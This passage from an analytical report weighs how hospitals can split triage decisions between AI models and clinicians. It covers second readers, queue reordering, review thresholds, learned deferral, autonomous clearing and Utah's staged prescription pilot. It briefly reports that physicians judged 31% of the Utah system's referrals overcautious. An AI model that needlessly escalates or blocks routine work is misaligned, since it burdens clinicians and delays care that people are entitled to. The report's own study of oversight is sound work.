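One reply is that imperfect review is still useful. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted about two thirds of the wrong answers, and without their review every wrong answer would have gone through. A rule against relying on oversight could also keep out tools that do more good than harm, especially where staff are scarce.

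Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. His critics' examples are consistent with this, since he asks for measured benefits. He is right that a hospital shouldn't count clinician review as a safeguard until someone has tested it. A simple test would be to give staff realistic simulated patients, including self-harm cases that the classifier doesn't flag, and record how many of those cases they find with the classifier on and off. A few hundred simulated assessments would be enough to detect a large drop in vigilance, and would take far less work than finding the same number of missed cases among real notes.

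### Whether clinicians make accurate models worse

Other critics think the clinician is the problem. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than the physicians. Everett and colleagues' model scored 90% alone, and clinicians working with it scored 82–85%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, while physicians who had seen its answers were right 82.6% of the time, so a physician who always accepted CORA's answer would have done better on those questions.

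*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 studies from many fields, including medicine. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

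*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), an update by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, the person or the AI. In medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

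These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the combination of person and model, which has to beat the better of two scores. That score is likely to have benefited from luck, especially in a small experiment. Participants also had little chance to learn. The typical study that Berger and colleagues re-examined had one session of 30 tasks, with no practice or feedback. When people received explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. When they received both, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the difference in results.

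The medical trials also leave out much of a clinician's work. In a written case, someone has already questioned and examined the patient and selected the relevant facts, and the model receives all of them. A model that interprets those facts better than physicians do might still do worse with a real patient whose triage note omits most of them.

The critics' argument depends on the model being more accurate than clinicians, and nobody has shown that the self-harm classifier is more accurate than emergency staff. It misses more than a quarter of the Latrobe cases that annotators could identify from the notes alone, although a nurse had recorded the evidence in every case. An attentive clinician who reads the note and talks to the patient should do better. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people outperform the AI, the two together tend to do better than either alone. The same would probably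 apply here if clinicians do outperform the classifier and its flags don't make them less attentive.

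## Dividing decisions between model and clinician

A hospital can let a model make some decisions and leave the rest to clinicians. These arrangements differ mainly in how much time they save and what happens to patients the model misses.

### The model as a second reader

In UK breast screening, two people read every mammogram, and arbitration settles any disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* lists replacing one reader with a model as a possible use of AI. Similarly, in an emergency department, a clinician could assess every patient, the self-harm classifier could separately classify the triage note, and a senior colleague could review any case where the two disagree.

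Suppose again that clinicians recognise 90% of self-harm cases, wrongly suspect self-harm in 0.2% of other patients, and make their errors independently of the classifier. At Latrobe, they and the classifier would disagree about roughly 1,240 of every 100,000 patients, or eight a week, and about 540 of those patients would be true cases. The 46 cases that both miss would never reach the senior colleague. This design also saves no time, because a clinician still assesses everyone.

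Keeping human readers allows care to continue when the software fails. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study in Aberdeen, an IT fault kept the images of 4,992 women (29%) from reaching the AI system. Human readers still read them, and found cancer at the same rate as in the other women. Among the 10,889 women in the final analysis, routine screening found 106 cancers and AI support found 11 more.

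### Moving patients up the queue

A model can also change the order in which staff see patients without removing anyone from the list. It scores each new note, and the software moves patients with high scores forward. Staff do the same number of assessments as before, so when one patient is seen sooner, others wait longer. If 20 patients are waiting for a clinician who spends ten minutes on each, moving the last patient to the front shortens her wait by 190 minutes and lengthens the wait of each of the other 19 by ten minutes.

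A self-harm patient whom the classifier misses waits ten minutes longer each time a flagged patient moves ahead in the queue. With about 11 flags a week at Latrobe, that would rarely happen. The danger is greater if the software sorts everyone by score, because new arrivals then keep moving ahead of the patients with the lowest scores. The patient who had taken "a lot of pain killers" scored 0.0002 and could wait for hours in a busy department. A maximum waiting time would limit this harm.

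The score is also a probability, not a measure of urgency. A shallow cut that the nurse describes clearly can score higher than a dangerous overdose. The nurse's urgency category should therefore come first, and the score should change the order only within a category.

General practices in England have a strong reason to want such help. According to *AI Triage in Primary Care*, monthly online consultations rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025. About 1,000 practices use the PATCHS system, which alerts both the patient and the staff when a request may describe an emergency, according to the trial registry ISRCTN. Alerting the patient gives some protection if nobody at the practice is looking at the queue.

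### Two thresholds with review in between

With two thresholds, the model handles the clear cases and a person reads the uncertain ones. In Rozova and colleagues' system, fewer than 3% of notes score above 0.1. They don't report this figure by hospital, but if it holds in Melbourne, the notes divide as follows.

| Score | What happens | Notes per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.32 | The system flags the patient | About 1,400 |
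| 0.1 to 0.32 | A person reads the note and decides | Under 1,600 |
| Below 0.1 | The patient gets ordinary care | Over 97,000 |

One flag in five is wrong, so a hospital using the flags for care would want someone to read the flagged notes too. Staff would then read every note scoring above 0.1, which is fewer than 3,000 per 100,000. Royal Melbourne averaged about 200 emergency patients a day in 2012–2021, so its staff would have read no more than about six notes a day.

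Because the classifier is well calibrated in Melbourne, between 10% and 32% of the notes in the middle band should be true cases. If the band holds 1,500 notes, it contains at least 150 of the 294 cases that the classifier now misses. A reader who recognised all 150 would raise sensitivity from 0.79 to about 0.90. The remaining missed cases, like the misspelled overdose note, score below 0.1, and nobody would read them.

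### Sampling the unflagged notes

To find out how many cases a model misses, someone has to read notes that it didn't flag. At Latrobe, the classifier leaves 98,252 of every 100,000 notes unflagged, and 459 of those unflagged notes (0.47%) are true cases. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged notes takes about 20 hours to label and should contain four or five missed cases.

One such sample gives a rough estimate. If the annotators find five cases, the classifier's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.89. Labelling 1,000 notes a month for a year would narrow the range to about 0.68 to 0.79, but would take 240 hours. A single sample can still reveal a severe failure. If the classifier missed most self-harm patients after a software change, for example, the annotators would find ten or more cases instead of four or five.

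A second model can make the search much more efficient. Chen and colleagues' language-model screen keeps 97–98% of self-harm cases and discards about 94–95% of all notes. Suppose the hospital samples only notes that pass this screen but weren't flagged by the older classifier. Even if every case the screen drops is one the classifier also missed, more than 400 of the 459 missed cases would be among roughly 4,000 notes. A sample of 1,000 would then contain about 100 missed cases instead of five. The hospital should still read some of the discarded notes, because the two models may miss the same kinds of cases.

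### Setting both thresholds again

Each hospital has to set both thresholds for itself, even if it uses the same model. Suppose a hospital differs from Melbourne only in having twice the prevalence, with 2.8% of notes describing self-harm. By the prevalence correction, a note scored 0.1 there has an 18% chance of being a true case. If the lower threshold stays at 0.1, the hospital leaves much riskier notes unread than Melbourne does. At a hospital with a prevalence of 0.5%, a note with the same score has a 4% chance, and staff spend more of their time reading notes that don't describe self-harm.

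Differences in local wording can also push true cases below the lower threshold. The hospital can check the upper threshold by reading flagged notes, but to check the lower one it must sample the notes below it. The middle band would also require staff to read about three notes a day in Melbourne, and a small hospital may have nobody free to read even a few.

### Learned deferral

Two thresholds take account of how uncertain the model is, but not of whether the clinician would do any better. Learned deferral uses both. For a case x, the rule passes the decision to a clinician if

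expected harm from the model's error > expected harm from the clinician's error + cost of the clinician's time

In an invented example, a missed case counts as 10 units of harm, a false alarm as 1 and a clinician's assessment as 0.5. A note with a 20% chance of being a true case falls below the 0.32 threshold, so the model would leave it unflagged, with an expected harm of 0.2 × 10, or 2. If a clinician recognises 90% of such cases, the expected harm from her decision is about 0.2. Adding 0.5 for the assessment brings the total to 0.7, so the rule defers to her. If clinicians recognised only one in five such cases, the total would be 2.1 and the rule would leave the note to the model.

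CoDoC, an early medical version from 2023, used a diagnostic model's confidence score to decide whether to accept the model's reading of an image or pass the image to a clinician. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), CoDoC improved specificity in tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis and needed fewer human reads than having one or two people read every image.

*L2D-Clinical* (2026) tested the idea on clinical text. On one task, a small language model scored an F1 of 0.887 alone and 0.980 when a learned rule passed 16.8% of cases to a larger model. Because the rule passed cases to another model rather than a clinician, the result doesn't show how well a model could share work with hospital staff. Learning such a rule also requires cases that both the model and the clinicians have judged. At Latrobe, clinicians would have to record their own judgements on about 15,000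 patients to cover 255 self-harm cases. The hospital would have to repeat at least some of that work when the model or the staff changed.

A model may also need missing information more than it needs a clinician's opinion. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) therefore lets language models ask a question as well as decide or defer. A triage model could ask the nurse how many tablets the patient took before deciding whether to defer. The tests used synthetic cases with no clinically validated answer for when deferral was right, so they can't distinguish necessary deferrals from needless ones.

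One simpler rule is to defer to a clinician when models disagree. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians had judged that 8.2% of the messages described a hazard. Thirteen AI tools read each message, and a clinician would review any message that at least two tools flagged.

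This rule sent clinicians 93.9% of the hazards, but also 878 of every 1,000 messages. Five of the 122 messages it cleared were hazards, a rate of 4%, or half the rate among all messages. A clinician who read 878 messages chosen at random would see about 88% of the hazards, so running thirteen tools gained only six percentage points. The calculation assumes that clinicians recognise every hazard they review.

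### Clearing low-risk cases without review

In autonomous clearing, the model removes the cases it classifies as safe and people handle the rest. The clearest current example is DERM, from the company Skin Analytics, which assesses photographs of skin lesions that family doctors have referred urgently as possible cancers. It can discharge a patient from the urgent pathway, while a dermatologist reviews any lesion it labels as cancer or pre-cancer. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes DERM as authorised to make these decisions without oversight.

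NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, conditionally recommended DERM in May 2025. In one real-world study, DERM found 94.0% of cancers, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists working from images. In another study, it found 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patients. The confidence intervals overlapped in both studies, but neither tested whether DERM was equivalent to the dermatologists.

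Without human review of DERM's discharges, fewer patients would be brought back, but more cancers could be missed. About 6% of urgent referrals are cancer, so 1,000 referrals include about 60 cancers. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives an expected discharge rate of around 30% for DERM, or 300 of those 1,000 patients. At a sensitivity of 95%, about three of the 300 would have cancer. An analysis for NICE suggested that human review could raise sensitivity to 98%, which would catch about two of the three. But reviewers at two hospital trusts overturned 40–50% of DERM's discharges, so they might bring back 120–150 of the 300 patients to find those two.

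NICE attached conditions to DERM's use while more evidence is gathered over three years. The NHS must monitor DERM's accuracy, and a health professional must review the results of people with black or brown skin, for whom data are scarce. The company must confirm each year that it is gathering the agreed evidence, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if it isn't. Patients whom DERM clears also get advice to seek help if the lesion changes, in case DERM was wrong.

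The share of cleared patients who have the condition can be a misleading measure of safety. About 1% of the patients DERM discharges would have cancer, compared with 0.47% of patients at Latrobe who have harmed themselves but are not flagged by the self-harm classifier, as a share of all unflagged patients. DERM finds about 95% of cancers, while the classifier finds 73% of self-harm cases. The classifier's share is lower only because self-harm is rarer in emergency notes than cancer is among urgent skin referrals.

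### Tests of AI triage

Language models have so far had mixed results in assigning priority. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with the physicians who had triaged 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The best, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the physician's category for 61.7% of patients. Their weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was about 0.47. This comparison treats the physician's category as correct, so some disagreements may not be the model's errors.

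In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini pairs of children's notes, drawn from 228,104 visits, and had it pick the more urgent child. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better when the two children differed more in urgency. Ordering a queue requires this kind of comparison, but patients in real queues are often close in urgency.

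Newer models did badly on the Medicaid messages. When instructed to put safety first, Claude Opus 4.7 found 30% of the hazards, GPT-5.5 found 32% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2%. Basu and colleagues had set in advance a minimum sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 for unsupervised triage, based on an autonomous eye-disease test that the FDA had authorised. No tool or combination of tools met this standard, and the best balanced single tool reached 0.59 on both measures. The three physicians agreed well about which messages were hazards (a kappa of 0.82), so vague labels alone probably don't explain the weak results. The models saw one message at a time and couldn't ask questions.

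ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises patients directly. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on variations of 60 cases written by clinicians, producing 960 responses. The system recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of impending respiratory failure it recommended an evaluation within 24–48 hours. Its crisis messages for suicidal thoughts appeared less often when the patient described a specific method, even though that signals greater danger.

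A model did better than nurses at the narrower task of predicting whether a patient would be admitted. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), 574 triage nurses at six New York hospitals made this prediction for 46,912 visits. They were right 81.6% of the time and identified 64.8% of the admissions. The model, which used the triage text and structured data, was right 85.4% of the time and identified 70.8% of the admissions.

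Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve accuracy, but this doesn't show that the nurses had nothing to add. The model's inputs already included the urgency score and the notes from triage. The method of combining the predictions was also crude, since it predicted admission only if the nurse and the model both did. The study is good evidence for using a model to plan beds, but admission isn't the same as urgency. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and go home the same day.

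In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies and found a pooled AUROC of 0.874 for predicting critical illness or deterioration in adults. Their exploratory model projected 12–38 fewer missed critical cases and 45–120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. They consider the evidence insufficient for routine use, partly because few studies reported calibration or errors at a threshold.

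In a trial by Taylor and colleagues, nurses stayed in charge of triage. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) reports that nurses with an AI tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and that patients moved through the department faster. These results support AI advice at triage, but they can't show how the tool would have performed without the nurses.

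### Utah's staged approach

Utah has gone further with a different task, letting an AI system renew prescriptions. The state waived laws that would have prevented this, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* explains that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which Doctronic's system can act alone in that class. The system covers 190 common medicines and excludes pain and ADHD drugs.

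In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

Reviewing 250 cases can't rule out rare but serious errors. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. A staged approach needs enough cases to detect such errors, and continued sampling after the reviews stop.

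### The case for autonomy

Supporters of autonomy compare the model with the care patients get now, which often includes a long wait. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Requiring review when nobody is free to do it prolongs the wait, and some patients get worse in the meantime.

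Automated triage may shorten waits in general practice too. Griffiths (2024), in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*, reports that the wait for a bookable appointment at a Surrey practice fell from 11 days to three after the practice introduced an autonomous triage system. That is a large gain for patients, but it came from a single practice, and a shorter wait doesn't prove that the right patients were seen first.

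Supporters also point out that software doesn't tire. Some models now outperform the people who would review them. OpenAI's o1 gave an exact or close diagnosis in 67% of 76 real emergency cases, compared with 50–55% for physicians, according to Black Enterprise's *Emergency Room Study Reveals AI Outperformed Doctors*. The studies of people working with AI suggest that a reviewer who is less accurate than the model can make the results worse by correcting it.

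### The case against

Opponents reply that triage is hardest when the patient gives little information. In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) argues that current systems can spot someone at risk of a heart attack but fail a woman who says only that she feels "just off". The 76 emergency cases don't settle this, because o1 worked from records that staff had already compiled. A nurse at the bedside can notice that a patient is confused or frightened and ask another question.

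Consistency also has a disadvantage, because a model that doesn't recognise a phrase makes the same mistake every time the phrase appears, at every hospital that uses the model, whereas a tired nurse makes mistakes with some of her patients. Good average results don't prevent this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found an average AUROC of about 0.89 for AI working alone, but a new screening programme could expect a value between 0.73 and 0.96. The review supports AI as a second reader but finds no adequate evidence for replacing the radiologist.

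Clinician shortages are a much stronger argument for letting a model decide alone on X-rays and skin lesions than on self-harm. An X-ray may wait a month for a specialist, whereas every emergency patient soon sees a nurse. Reading roughly six notes a day at Royal Melbourne would take a few minutes, so removing the reader would save very little time and leave false alarms uncorrected. Letting a model decide alone makes more sense for counting cases, where no patient's care depends on a single note.

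### Conditions for giving a model more independence

Both sides could accept more autonomy for the model if the hospital had good evidence from its own patients. That evidence would come from labelled local notes, including unflagged ones, and a silent trial before the model affects care. During a supervised period, the hospital should also score the model's output before clinicians correct it, because good results after correction may be due to the clinicians. Supervision also tends to weaken over time. BioSpace's *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process* describes a British regulator's finding that users scrutinise a system less as it proves reliable.

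The decision should also be easy to reverse. Moving a patient forward in a queue is easier to undo than sending her home, and a patient with a skin lesion can return if it changes. An emergency patient who deteriorates in the waiting room may not get that chance, so staff need to reassess waiting patients. The law may limit the options too, because American regulators treat urgent decisions more strictly.

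Staff need a fallback they have practised. If the Aberdeen fault had occurred in a system with no human readers, nobody would have read the images of nearly 5,000 women until someone noticed the fault. A hospital could switch the model off for a shift every few months to check that staff can still triage everyone and that the department can cope with the extra work.

Someone has to be responsible when no clinician has reviewed a decision. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician, but Michelle Mello of Stanford argues that its contract with Utah doesn't make clear who is accountable for injuries, TechTarget reports. The UK regulator has accepted all 44 recommendations of the national commission on AI in healthcare, including staged authorisation. However, Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring*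 (2026) notes that the law hasn't changed yet. Until it does, a hospital that lets a model act alone should name the person who can switch it off and agree in writing who compensates a patient it harms.
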